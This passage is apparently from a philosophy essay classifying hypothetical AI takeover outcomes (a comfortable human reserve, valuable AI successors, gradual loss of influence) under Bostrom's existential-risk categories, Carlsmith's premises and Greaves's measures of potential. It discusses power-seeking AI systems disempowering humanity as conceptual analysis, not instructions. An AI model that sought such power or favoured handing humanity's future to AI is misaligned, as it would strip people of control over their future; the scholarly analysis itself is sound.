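Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the most influential definitions already rest on answers to these questions that most people would reject. They call the approach behind the definitions "techno-utopian" and trace it to several beliefs. Transhumanists see value in exploring ways of living beyond the human. Total utilitarians seek the greatest possible sum of well-being, no matter who has it. Strong longtermists think that, in at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever is best for the very long-run future.

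They read this approach as preventing existential risk so that humans survive to give rise to a more valuable species. They cite Bostrom's remark that closing off changes to human biology could be an existential catastrophe. They also give an example in which humans live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts this future in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war, and they think many people would find that hard to accept.

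Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They accept that a view's popularity doesn't settle whether it is right, but they argue that relying on one uncommon view in a field that concerns everyone is risky and undemocratic when so much is uncertain. They want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are good, and they want the public to have a say in that question.

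Under their proposal, we would describe what happened to humans in a future without human influence and evaluate it later. Cases 1 and 2 would get the same description, and people would argue about AI consciousness openly, as a moral and philosophical question. But we wouldn't learn from the description whether the outcome is among the worst possible, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether it is an existential catastrophe.

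Bostrom's 2013 paper partly answers this criticism, though it appeared long before it. He acknowledges that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative and compares it to "democracy". Nobody needs a theory of politics to see that a jar of pebbles isn't a democracy, but some real cases call for a judgement. Similarly, almost everyone would agree that it would be an existential catastrophe if all that remained of humanity were a small population living miserably in a ruined ecosystem, surrounded by powerful technology that it doesn't use.

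Bostrom also argues that you don't have to be a utilitarian to want to prevent existential catastrophes. Besides Adams's view, he mentions the many strong preferences that such a catastrophe would frustrate and a possible duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. He adds that people who want policy to come from informed democratic deliberation should support prevention if most of the world would favour it on reflection, which he finds plausible. Greaves notes that even people who doubt that extinction would be very bad probably have a use for the concept of existential catastrophe, since they are likely to apply it to some other outcomes, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover.

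These replies show that the definitions don't require utilitarianism. We can count justice, continuity or self-government as part of "value" and still apply most of the definitions. Bostrom asks only that humanity realise a reasonably large part of its potential, and a civilization can count as technologically mature without using all the technologies available to it. Cremer and Kemp therefore also overstate their case when they write that, under this approach, anything short of fully exploiting the available matter is a failure.

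Their example of a billion sustainable years is more damaging. Bostrom says he defines permanent stagnation by purely descriptive criteria, so a humanity that never reaches technological maturity counts as permanently stagnant whatever we value. People with many different moral views may agree that existential catastrophes are bad without agreeing on which outcomes qualify. For example, a total utilitarian and a follower of Adams could both be determined to prevent every existential catastrophe and still disagree about whether case 2 is one.

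### Carlsmith's last premise

Most arguments about AI takeover pass quickly over the step from disempowerment to existential catastrophe. Carlsmith makes it a separate premise, the last of six. The first five say, roughly, that by 2070:

1. people will be able to build AI systems that make plans and understand how power works
2. there will be strong incentives to do so
3. systems that seek power in unintended ways will be much easier to build than safe ones, and will still look attractive to use
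4. some of them will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage
5. this will end in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans

The sixth premise is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Loosely following Ord, Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which human civilization could realistically develop. He invites readers to substitute their own definition.

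He gives the sixth premise a probability of 95%, assuming the other five are true, but admits he hasn't thought about it very much. His stated reason is that permanent and unintentional disempowerment is very likely to be catastrophic for the potential value of civilization's future. His doubts about whether AI systems would come to share good goals support this, because the premise would be false if the systems created a good enough future themselves.

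The premise barely changes his overall estimate. His probabilities for the first five are 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40%, which multiply to about 5.4%. Including the sixth lowers this to about 5.1%, which he reports as roughly 5%. (In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%.) Someone who accepted his first five numbers but thought AI successors were as likely as not to create a good enough future would put the sixth at 50% and get about 2.7%.

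Carlsmith's 95% covers all the ways in which AI systems might disempower humanity, so it isn't his confidence about any single test case. Under his definition, case 1 looks like the kind of outcome that makes him so confident, and outcomes like case 2 seem to be why he isn't certain. His argument leaves out scenarios like case 4, in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

Carlsmith stresses the word "unintentional". He thinks sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may ultimately be the right path for humanity, but he wants people to choose it deliberately and with full knowledge. He wants us to avoid losing control before we are mature enough to choose wisely, which makes control valuable mainly as a means. His argument doesn't rest on humans having some deep right to power over the AI systems they build. In a later interview on the podcast The Trajectory,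 he described a "worthy successor" as a civilization guided towards greater wisdom, with AI systems as tools that help people think more clearly.

It is hard to say whether the loss in case 6 is unintentional, because nobody chose the end state but people chose many of the steps that led to it, perhaps for sensible reasons each time. A deliberate handover could be just as hard to classify. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats the ability to set humanity's goals as part of control, and warns that an ideology of handing this ability to AI could soon gain support. It mentions "AI successionists", who are open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it, and a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI god.

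If such a movement persuaded everyone, the handover would be intentional, but people might understand little about what they were giving up or to whom. Carlsmith's premise doesn't cover that case, though his reasons for wanting an informed choice would still apply. For a welfarist, the handover is a catastrophe only if the AI systems use the future badly. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would also want to know whether people understood the choice and whether later generations could reverse it.

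## Placing the case in Bostrom's categories of 2002 and 2013

Once we have settled whose future counts, we can ask what kind of existential catastrophe, if any, a loss of influence would be. Bostrom sorted existential risks into four kinds in 2002 and into four different kinds in 2013. Neither list includes disempowerment, so we have to put each of the six test cases in the closest category. With the 2002 list, the choice depends largely on whether a civilization of AI systems counts as "posthuman".

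### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002 Bostrom named two of his four categories of existential risk, bangs and whimpers, after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "Not with a bang but a whimper". A bang is the fairly sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, through an accident or deliberate destruction. His examples include nuclear war, a genetically engineered virus, an asteroid impact, tiny self-copying robots that eat the biosphere, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in.

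In a crunch, human life continues in some form, but humankind permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity, a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. After a collapse of civilization, for example, the survivors might never regain modern technology because earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach. The technology needed to become posthuman might also be too difficult to develop. Or a fundamentalist world government might stop progress and use surveillance or mind control to stay in power forever, a scenario Bostrom compares to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*.

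In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". Bostrom imagines an upload, a person's mind running on a computer that reproduces the workings of their brain. The upload becomes more intelligent, uses that intelligence to find further improvements, and soon far surpasses everyone else. If it is selfish and stops others from doing the same, the whole future might reflect one individual's preferences.

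In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but changes gradually and irreversibly until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a tiny degree. This could happen through competition or through conquest by hostile aliens with better technology. Bostrom calls the alien conquest a whimper because our civilization would by then be so widely spread that destroying it would take a long time.

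These categories depend mainly on the outcome, not on its cause. A badly programmed superintelligence (an AI system far more intelligent than any human) can cause a bang or a shriek. In the bang, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, it takes over and pursues goals that people gave it by mistake. A world government causes a crunch if it stops technological progress, and a shriek if it has posthuman technology but realizes very few of the good things that technology makes possible. Nuclear war could be a bang or a crunch, depending on whether anyone survives.

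Bostrom's categories classify outcomes rather than AI systems. *Existential risk*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, puts "unfriendly AI" under bangs and a "flawed friendly AI" that misinterprets our values under shrieks. Bostrom doesn't draw that distinction. He describes the superintelligence as "badly programmed" under both headings, and the same programming error could lead to either outcome. If we know only that an AI system with the wrong goals has taken over, we can't choose a category, because we don't know whether humans survived or what the system did next.

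### Does an AI civilization count as posthumanity?

Case 1, the comfortable reserve, could be a crunch or a shriek. If the AI systems aren't a form of posthumanity, human life continues but never becomes posthuman, which is a crunch. If they are, posthumanity has arisen but contains almost nothing we value, which is a shriek.

In a note, Bostrom describes posthumanity as a society of highly enhanced beings "that we might one day be able to become". On a narrow reading, posthumans must be people who have changed, or at least their descendants, which could include uploads but not AI systems that engineers built from scratch. On a broader reading, our civilization becomes posthuman when such systems become part of it, even if no individual human changes.

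The note refers readers to the *Transhumanist FAQ*. In a later version, Bostrom (2003) writes that posthumans "could be completely synthetic artificial intelligences", which favours the broad reading. He adds that the word doesn't imply that no humans are left, so the people on the reserve don't prevent the AI civilization from being posthuman. But he applies the word only to beings whose basic capacities radically exceed those of present humans, not to everything that comes after the human era.

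Another version of the *FAQ* shows how the two readings became mixed up. It defines a posthuman as a "human successor" that has been "transformed and augmented" until it is no longer a mere human. This sounds like a changed person, but the next sentence allows posthumans to be completely synthetic.

The passage closest to case 1 is a note to the list of crunches, in which Bostrom considers a badly programmed superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely. He questions whether this could be a "whimper". The superintelligence would have to be too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself; "otherwise this would be a shriek". He must have meant "crunch", since the note belongs to the crunches and a whimper requires a posthuman civilization. The version in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* contains the same apparent slip.

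By this standard, case 1 is a shriek, because AI systems that hold all power and shape the whole future are hardly limited. It would be a crunch if the system were good enough at surveillance and weapons to keep humans from advancing but could do little else.

Consciousness seems to affect how desirable posthumanity is, rather than whether it exists, so case 1 could count as posthuman even if its AI systems have no experiences. One might object that a society of enhanced beings needs somebody in it, and the 2003 FAQ does describe posthumans as having experiences that we can't imagine. But the note about a superintelligence that holds humanity back mentions only how limited the system is, not whether it is conscious. In an appendix to the 2002 paper, Bostrom also suggests that the most successful activities in a posthuman world might not involve any consciousness. He presents this as a way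 for a posthuman world to lose what we value, but still calls the world posthuman.

The broad reading still has a problem. If a superintelligence is a form of posthumanity, then apparently so is the one that turns the solar system into a calculating device, and that outcome should be a shriek. Intelligent life that originated on Earth hasn't even died out, because the superintelligence is an example of it. Yet Bostrom lists the outcome as a bang, so the 2002 paper doesn't apply one rule consistently. He may have thought that a lone calculating machine isn't a society, or he may have been using "intelligent life" to mean humans at that point.

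Case 1 is an existential catastrophe whether it is classed as a crunch or a shriek, but the label could affect how seriously people take it. Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang and advised against letting crunches dominate our thinking, whereas he gave shrieks "substantial probability". Someone who classed the comfortable reserve as a crunch might therefore dismiss it too quickly.

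The classification of case 2 depends much more on how "posthumanity" is read. If the flourishing AI civilization is a form of posthumanity and realizes a wide range of what is desirable, the outcome fits none of the four categories. If posthumans have to be people who have changed, the humans in case 2 have permanently lost the chance to become posthuman, so the outcome is a crunch and therefore an existential catastrophe.

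The broad reading makes better sense of the paper as a whole. The four categories are supposed to divide up the existential risks, and the general definition concerns the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, which case 2 largely fulfils. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom founded, also supports this reading. It states that replacing ourselves with intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be if the machines' quality of life were far inferior to ours.

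Case 2 could still be a shriek for a different reason. Bostrom mentions that part of what makes a posthuman world desirable may be that as many people alive today as possible get to live in it. On that view, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone now alive would have died by then. He leaves open whether we should define "desirable" in this way. If we did, an AI civilization that flourished without us would lack much of what is desirable, however happy its members were.

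The test cases leave open whether the people on the reserve can enhance themselves. If the AI systems in case 1 let them live for thousands of years and become far more intelligent, but still gave them no say beyond Earth, these people would be posthuman on any reading, so the outcome couldn't be a crunch. It would probably still be a shriek, because they would have only one planet.

### Small groups and repressive regimes

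Case 4, the small ruling group, closely matches one of the shrieks. Bostrom describes a repressive world government that a few people might form if they controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. If the superintelligence quickly became powerful enough to take over the world, the future might reflect only its owners' or designers' peculiar values.

He adds that whether this is a shriek depends on those values. A group that wanted to fill the galaxy with flourishing people might create a rather good posthuman world, and that outcome wouldn't be a shriek just because the group was small. Case 4 doesn't specify what the rulers want, so the 2002 paper gives only a conditional answer.

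The following year, Bostrom was less cautious. In the FAQ, he says that a superintelligence built to serve one person or a small group "constitutes an existential risk" because most of humanity's potential would be permanently lost and at most a tiny fraction of humans would enjoy the benefits of posthumanity. Whether that potential would be lost still depends on what the rulers do. The second reason adds a concern with distribution, which could count against rulers who built a magnificent civilization for themselves, but not against rulers who shared the benefits and kept all the power.

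In case 3, humans live badly under permanent rule. This is a crunch if the rulers permanently hold back technology, and a shriek if they have posthuman technology but use it to achieve little of value. How miserable the humans are doesn't determine the category. Bostrom uses Huxley's world as his example of a crunch, although its citizens are mostly content. The future in which one upload gets its way is a shriek even though it could be much worse than a crunch, since Bostrom notes that such a world might be "worse than worthless".

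### Is a gradual loss of influence a whimper?

Case 6 is not a whimper, although the loss is slow and nobody seizes power, because a whimper begins with a posthuman civilization and case 6 begins with present-day people handing over their jobs and decisions. Bloom and colleagues describe whimpers as futures in which humanity endures but achieves only a fraction of its potential. Their summary omits the requirement that a posthuman civilization comes first. Without that requirement, almost any future in which humans survive without influence would be a whimper.

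Whether case 6 meets the requirement depends on whether AI systems become far more capable than humans before or after people lose their influence. If the systems become that capable while people still own the companies and choose the governments, the society is already posthuman on the broad reading, and a later, gradual loss of influence is a whimper. If people lose their influence first, the civilization has never been both posthuman and good, so the outcome is a shriek, like case 1.

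In the appendix to his 2002 paper, Bostrom explains how evolution in a posthuman world might destroy what we value. Human biological evolution is slow because generations are long, but uploads and AI systems could copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves on purpose. The activities we value may not be the most productive ones. Bostrom calls agents who spend some of their resources on unproductive activities "hobbyists" and expects them to lose ground to competitors who spend everything on growth.

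The hobbyists might keep what they have while their share of the total shrinks, or they might lose possessions until they die out. Bostrom thinks near-perfect enforcement of property rights, perhaps across cosmic distances, would limit the damage to a shrinking share. He says this outcome "may or may not qualify as a whimper", depending on how much potential is lost as the other types take over.

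The distinction resembles the one that Kulveit and colleagues later drew between relative and absolute disempowerment. The humans in case 6 are like hobbyists with secure property. They remain comfortable, but a growing part of the world belongs to systems with other goals. Their comfort doesn't rule out a whimper, because the classification depends on whether the rest of the civilization contains anything of value. In the end state of case 6, the rest of the civilization contains nothing of value.

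Bostrom thinks the only way to avoid a whimper may be to change the competition, for instance by taxing everyone except the hobbyists. If one society did this alone, rivals that didn't would outgrow it. He therefore suggests that this may require a "singleton", a world with a single independent decision-maker at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and it could contain many independent groups. He also warns that the process may be difficult or impossible to stop once it starts, so the important choices may come long before anyone notices a loss.

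A world government that can stop harmful competition might also be able to impose the permanent rule of case 3 or case 4. Bostrom made a similar point in 2013, when he wrote that global coordination strong enough to monitor the entire population would create very significant existential risks of its own if it lacked adequate safeguards.

### The four classes of 2013

In his revised classification, Bostrom replaced posthumanity with technological maturity, meaning a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. He defined four classes:

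- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity does become technologically mature, but the result is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, but later developments permanently ruin them.

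A technologically mature civilization could presumably settle space with self-copying probes, redesign human biology and build conscious superintelligent minds. It doesn't need to have done any of this, as long as it could do so quickly and easily. Bostrom says that a sufficiently powerful civilization of superintelligent machines would qualify.

Stagnation takes three forms. Civilization might collapse and never recover, go through an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, or level off far below technological maturity. Bostrom doubts that a cycle could continue for very long, because each round could instead lead to maturity or extinction.

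Flawed realization takes two forms. In "unconsummated" realization, humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. In "ephemeral" realization, humanity uses the technology well at first, but the arrangement is bound to fail, perhaps because humanity has split into factions that can never reunite. Bostrom includes harmful competition among AI systems in this second form. The 2002 whimper in which evolution erodes human values therefore counts as a flawed realization in the 2013 categories if the flaw was present when humanity reached technological maturity.

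That leaves little in the class of subsequent ruination. Bostrom thinks the main dangers might be hostile aliens and, if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it. A mature civilization would be spread over many worlds, would have few dangerous technologies left to discover, and could get advice from superintelligent systems. He sees no practical need to worry about this class, since all we can do about it now is reach maturity in good condition.

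Extinction and stagnation are descriptive classes, which we can apply if we know whether humanity survives and how far its technology develops. Flawed realization and subsequent ruination also require a judgement about whether the result is good. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article on the website of the technology-ethics institute IEET, calls the definition in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life "thoroughly normative", unlike a definition based only on whether our species survives. This is too strong for the 2013 version, because two of its four classes need no value judgement. But it is nearly right for survival without influence, since most of the six cases fall under flawed realization or subsequent ruination.

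The value judgement depends on whether a realization is "dismally" and "irremediably" flawed. It is dismally flawed if only a small part of the value that could have existed comes to exist, and irremediably flawed if nobody can feasibly put it right later. Bostrom warns against judging this by how things look soon after humanity reaches maturity. A civilization that starts on one planet would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually control, so nearly all its potential value lies much later. He calls a delay of several million years "brief". The judgement should instead depend on whether the early arrangements put civilization on a path to using most of those resources well.

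This makes the good lives in case 1 count for less than one might expect. The lives of billions of happy people have enormous value by present standards, but if those people stay on one planet while AI systems use everything else for nothing of value, that is a tiny part of the value the future could have held.

### Two of Bostrom's examples

Bostrom's example of unconsummated realization is a wealthy world of machines without consciousness, a scenario that closely resembles case 1. He calls this world "in a relevant sense uninhabited" because arguably nobody who mattered morally would be there to enjoy it.

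Case 1 is better than Bostrom's example because its world is inhabited, though only in one small place, but it belongs to the same class. Bostrom doesn't require consciousness to vanish altogether. A world could also be an unconsummated realization if it contained far less consciousness than a better use of resources would have produced, a description that fits case 1 very well.

He then adds two variations. A future might contain a vast number of minds that are much less happy than they could have been, or a vast number of very happy minds while "some other crucial ingredient" of the best futures is missing. The second could apply to case 2, but only if human self-government is such an ingredient and accounts for most of the possible value.

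Bostrom describes a small, miserable human population in a wrecked ecosystem to show that some of these value judgements are easy. The population has "great but unused" technology, which makes this a flawed realization rather than permanent stagnation, since a civilization can be technologically mature without using its technology. If these people had also lost the technology and nobody could ever rebuild it, the case would be permanent stagnation.

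The example is convincing partly because its people are few and unhappy and their surroundings are ruined. In case 1, billions of people live well, and we can suppose that the Earth is in excellent condition. The two outcomes may waste similar amounts of the possible future, but agreeing about the miserable population doesn't commit anyone to the same verdict on the comfortable one. To reach that verdict on case 1, people also have to accept that an unrealized future among the stars is a loss large enough to outweigh how well everyone is doing.

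Another of Bostrom's examples shows how people could enter such a future willingly. A completely reliable genie offers humanity any future it wants, and everyone agrees on a wish. Bostrom says there is still a serious existential risk, because the future they choose might be dismally flawed even though it seemed best when they chose it. Similarly, people who wanted to create the successors of case 2 could wish for case 1 if they were wrong about which machines are conscious.

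### The six cases under both lists

The table assumes that AI systems can count as posthumanity and that those in cases 1, 2, 5 and 6 reach technological maturity.

| Case | Category in 2002 | Class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Comfortable reserve** | Shriek | Flawed realization |
| **2. Valuable successors** | None, unless "desirable" refers specially to people alive today | None, unless most of the possible value depends on something that is missing |
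| **3. Miserable subjects** | Crunch if the rulers block technology; shriek if they use it badly | Permanent stagnation if they block it; flawed realization if they use it badly |
| **4. Small ruling group** | Shriek if the group's values are narrow or bad | Flawed realization on the same condition, or permanent stagnation if the group blocks technology |
| **5. Slim chance of recovery** | As case 1, if the loss still counts as permanent | As case 1, if nobody can feasibly put it right |
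| **6. Gradual loss** | Shriek, or whimper if a good posthuman civilization came first | Flawed realization, or subsequent ruination if prospects were good at maturity |

The 2013 revision settles the argument about posthumanity. Under the 2002 categories, anyone classifying a case had to decide whether AI systems were something "we" might become. Bostrom's broad definition of humanity in 2013 included such systems, and he said that a civilization of machines could be technologically mature. It no longer matters whether any human has become posthuman, so Case 2 can't be permanent stagnation just because the people on the reserve stay as they are.

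The revision also makes case 6 somewhat easier to place, because we now ask what prospects a society of humans and AI systems had when it reached technological maturity, and no longer have to find the moment it became posthuman. If people had already lost their influence, or were bound to lose it, to systems that would waste the future, the outcome is a flawed realization. It is subsequent ruination only if the prospects were good then and something went wrong later. Flawed realization is much more likely, since the gradual account depends on competition that is already under way.

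Case 5 remains conditional, though the wording of the condition has changed. A 2% chance that humans regain their influence may or may not make recovery "feasible", just as it may or may not make a loss less than permanent. Case 4 also remains conditional, because its classification depends on what the ruling group wants, whichever terms we use.

The table leaves out an uncomfortable version of case 3, in which the rulers are conscious AI systems that flourish across the galaxy while keeping a few billion humans in misery on Earth. If we simply add up the value, the suffering may be small compared with the good lives elsewhere, so this future might not count as dismally flawed. Someone who thinks that no amount of flourishing could make up for permanent oppression has to include that in their account of value, because neither list contains a separate rule against oppression.

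The revision also has an odd consequence for extinction. Suppose AI systems without experiences kill every human and go on to build a technologically mature civilization. Most people would call this human extinction, but by Bostrom's definition intelligent life from Earth has survived and reached maturity. The outcome is therefore a flawed realization, as his example of the unconscious machines confirms. This puts the murder of everyone in the same class as case 1, where everyone lives comfortably, because the classes depend on what happens to the future as a whole and not on how badly the people alive at the time are treated.

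Whether the AI systems keep developing matters more. If the systems in case 1 stopped far below technological maturity and kept everyone else there too, the outcome would be permanent stagnation, and we could classify it without deciding whether consciousness matters or how much a comfortable life is worth. If they reach maturity, we have to answer both questions to classify the outcome, even if the human lives in it are the same.

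### Comfort and the two grids

Both papers also contain a grid that sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The 2002 version of Bostrom's grid has six boxes, each with an example:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| **Local** | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| **Global** | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

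By 2013, Bostrom had divided the scope of risks into five levels. Above "global" he added "trans-generational" for risks that affect many generations and "pan-generational" for those that affect all, or almost all, future generations. Severity now ranged from "imperceptible" through "endurable" to "crushing". He classed a risk as existential if it was at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity.

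The change in scope specifies how long a disaster must last, which "global" left vague. A permanent loss of influence affects every later generation, so five of the six cases clearly have the widest scope. Case 5 is less clear because later generations have a small chance of escaping.

The change in how severity is defined makes comfortable people harder to classify. Under the 2002 definition, a harm could be terminal because it permanently kept people from the kind of life they aspired to, even if they weren't in pain. A lifetime prison sentence would presumably still count if the prison had good food and a library. If the people on the reserve want to help decide what becomes of civilization, they are permanently kept from the kind of life they aspire to.

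Whether the loss is terminal under the 2002 wording depends on what the survivors aspire to. Someone who hopes to bring up children, play music and grow old among friends can still do so in case 1. After a few generations, most people on the reserve might have no larger ambitions, either because they have adapted or because the AI systems have shaped their culture. It would be strange if this made the loss any less terminal, since a prison is still a prison when the prisoners' children no longer think about leaving. The 2002 wording works better when applied to the lives people would aspire to if they understood what was possible, although Bostrom doesn't say so.

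In 2013, Bostrom defined "crushing" as death or "a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life". The humans in case 1 haven't suffered such a reduction compared with people today, and may well be better off. On the most natural reading, the harm to them isn't crushing, so case 1 falls outside the box for existential risks, while case 3 clearly falls inside it. Bostrom also mentions that one could extend the scale to "hellish" severity for conditions much worse than death, which the worst versions of case 3 might reach.

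Yet case 1 is a flawed realization, and Bostrom says that all the classes besides extinction also involve "pan-generational crushing". These claims are consistent only if "crushing" means a reduction in quality of life relative to what could have been, not to the present. His account of stagnation requires this reading. He allows that progress might level off "somewhat higher than the present level" and still calls this an existential catastrophe, although people would be at least as well off materially as they are now.

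With that comparison, comfortable people can suffer a crushing loss if they, or the people who would have lived in their place, could have had far better lives. Few readers would expect "crushing" to be used this way. This reading also misses much of what is wrong with case 1, where the greatest loss may be the vast number of good lives that are never lived. A grid that measures how badly an event affects a population isn't well suited to a loss of that kind.

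Bostrom probably did not mean the new wording to exclude comfortable survivors. The Future of Humanity Institute page uses the 2013 definition of existential risk, but it still explains catastrophes that humanity survives with the old comparison to a lifetime in prison or severe brain damage. When the grid and the classes seem to disagree, the classes are the safer guide, because Bostrom defines them exactly and offers the grid only as a rough description of a risk's seriousness.

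## Applying the clause "permanently and drastically curtail its potential"

We can also apply Bostrom's general definition directly, without choosing a category. Under his 2002 wording, an outcome that leaves intelligent life alive is still existential if it would "permanently and drastically curtail" that life's potential. To apply this clause, we have to specify whose potential is at stake, what it was before humans lost their influence, and how much of it is left. Then we can judge whether the loss is drastic and whether it is permanent.

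"Its potential" means the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, which in Bostrom's broad sense includes successors. Case 6 is fairly easy to test because the clause is about an outcome rather than an event. We can assess how much potential remains in the end state without knowing when humans lost their influence.

### Potential for what?

The 2002 clause doesn't specify what intelligent life has the potential to do. If that potential were for technological progress and economic growth, case 1 would involve no loss, because the AI systems can presumably take both as far as humans could have.

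The IEET article describes an extreme result of this reading. Someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist, and the upload makes many copies of itself. The copies become superintelligent, destroy humanity, settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. If potential means technology and growth, the copies have fulfilled it, so killing every human is not an existential catastrophe under the clause.

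The article adds that no facts could settle what "potential" means. An anarcho-primitivist might think that life reaches its full potential when people return to hunting and gathering. By that standard, the people in case 1 may have lost none of their potential if the AI systems let them hunt and gather. Others would measure progress by happiness rather than economic output.

The 2013 wording narrows the question to "desirable" development, but it still doesn't specify how a range of possible futures determines a single amount of potential. Ord leaves this open, and Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his remark that he is making "a deliberate choice not to define" it precisely.

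### Three measures of potential

Greaves considers three ways to fill this gap:

- **Best case:** potential is the value of the best future that is still possible.
- **Expected value:** potential is simply the expected value of the future.
- **Best effort:** potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course of action open to it.

The best-case measure is probably closest to the everyday meaning of "potential". Presumably, a future that has become impossible can't become possible again. Greaves gives the example of someone who skips a party and so forever loses the chance of a life with a person they would have met there. Potential in this sense can never rise, so any loss of it is automatically permanent.

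Greaves rejects this measure for two reasons. One is that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even if humanity died out, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back in place. The best possible future would then be as good as before, so even extinction wouldn't reduce our potential. We could reply that only realistic possibilities count. But a possibility is realistic if it is likely enough, so this reply brings in probabilities and leads towards expected value.

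Her other reason is that a tiny chance of a wonderful future keeps the best case just as high as a large chance would. In case 1, humans have no chance of recovery. If we take that literally, the best remaining future is a comfortable life on one planet, and potential has collapsed. In case 5, humans have a 2% chance of achieving everything they could have achieved before. The best remaining future is the one in which they do, so by the best-case measure there is no loss. It would be very odd if a 2% chance made the difference between an existential catastrophe and no loss.

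Using expected value avoids this. If regaining influence would fully restore humanity's earlier prospects, case 5 keeps about 2% of them, plus most of whatever the comfortable reserve is worth. Case 5 is slightly better than case 1, but the two will nearly always be classified the same way.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out another difficulty with Bostrom's definition, which they read as comparing us with the most optimistic future we could reach. On that reading, if humanity had a small chance of something wonderful and it didn't happen, that would be a catastrophe, even if things went about as well as anyone expected.

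### What powerless people could still do

Greaves thinks the best-effort measure isn't fruitful either. People worry about many scenarios, such as a permanent totalitarian dictatorship, because they don't expect humanity to do what is best. If we calculate humanity's potential by assuming that everyone acts well, we have already assumed that no such dictatorship will occur.

This objection is most convincing when the people doing the damage are part of humanity. The small group in case 4 could give up its power, share it, or at least use it for everyone's benefit. By the best-effort measure, humanity in case 4 has therefore kept its potential, no matter how selfish the rulers are or how unlikely they are to change.

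The objection seems weaker for case 1, where the people who might act well have no power. They can bring up their children kindly, write good books and plead with the AI systems to make better use of the galaxy, but the systems are indifferent to human values, and nothing people do will affect what happens beyond the reserve. The future would hardly be better even if everyone behaved perfectly, so almost all the potential has gone on the best-effort measure, as it has on expected value.

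That verdict changes if the AI systems count as part of humanity, as they seem to under Bostrom's definition. The best course open to Earth-originating intelligent life as a whole would then be for the systems to fill the galaxy with flourishing beings, which they are able to do but have no interest in doing. By the best-effort measure, potential would be intact and case 1 wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, which seems clearly wrong. Anyone who wants to use the measure would do better to adopt Ord's account of humanity, which probably excludes these systems.

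In case 5, the result by the best-effort measure depends on what the 2% is a chance of. If it is the chance that the AI systems develop a fault, which people can do nothing to bring about, acting well would leave it at 2%. But it might instead be the chance that billions of people will join a revolt that would certainly succeed if they all took part. If we assume that humanity follows its best course, the revolt happens and works, so very little potential is missing by this measure. By expected value, the two versions are alike, because in both humans will almost certainly never regain their influence.

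People who will almost certainly live under AI rule forever have suffered much the same loss whether a machine fault or a failure to cooperate keeps them from freedom. We still have some reason to distinguish the two versions, since in the second we might naturally say that people are wasting their potential rather than that they have lost it. The best-effort and expected-value measures differ in the same way in the middle stages of case 6. By the best-effort measure, potential survives until people could no longer take back control even if they all acted together. Expected value falls earlier, when they become unlikely to do so.

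Greaves concludes that definitions based on potential are fine in principle, but that they are equivalent to definitions based on expected value when "potential" is properly understood. She would rather leave the word out of the official definition because it adds confusion but no content. Her view seems right for futures in which humans survive without influence, since the other two measures make the classification depend on remote possibilities or on good behaviour that nobody expects.

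### A slim chance of recovery

Replacing "potential" with expected value doesn't settle how to apply the word "permanently". In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example B, humanity has only a slight chance of escaping the totalitarian regime. They find that Bostrom's definition leads to strange conclusions whether or not entering the regime counts as an existential catastrophe.

Suppose a regime takes over, but humanity might later escape and recover. If we don't count the takeover as an existential catastrophe, we exclude an outcome that we should try to avoid for the same reasons we try to avoid existential catastrophes. If we do count it, we may have to reverse that judgment, because a recovery would mean the loss of potential wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord attribute the problem to treating potential as either present or absent, when the regime reduces it without eliminating it. Their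 own definition avoids the problem by classifying the takeover according to how far it lowers expected value.

In Greaves's version, the "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", the chance of overthrow is about 1%. She regards this chance as a good feature, but still classifies the situation as an existential catastrophe. She concludes that an event can be an existential catastrophe because it makes much worse futures far more likely, even if better ones remain possible. If the label depended instead on how history turned out, she notes, we could say only that the takeover was about 99% likely to be an existential catastrophe.

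In case 5, the corresponding figure would be 98%. Someone on the reserve who used "permanently" in this strict sense would have to wait until the end of history to find out whether an existential catastrophe had happened. It is more practical to call a loss permanent if recovery is very unlikely. Ord uses the word in roughly this way. He writes that "losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures", and in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery". Ord doesn't say how small a chance must be to count as remote, though 2% surely does and 30% surely doesn't.

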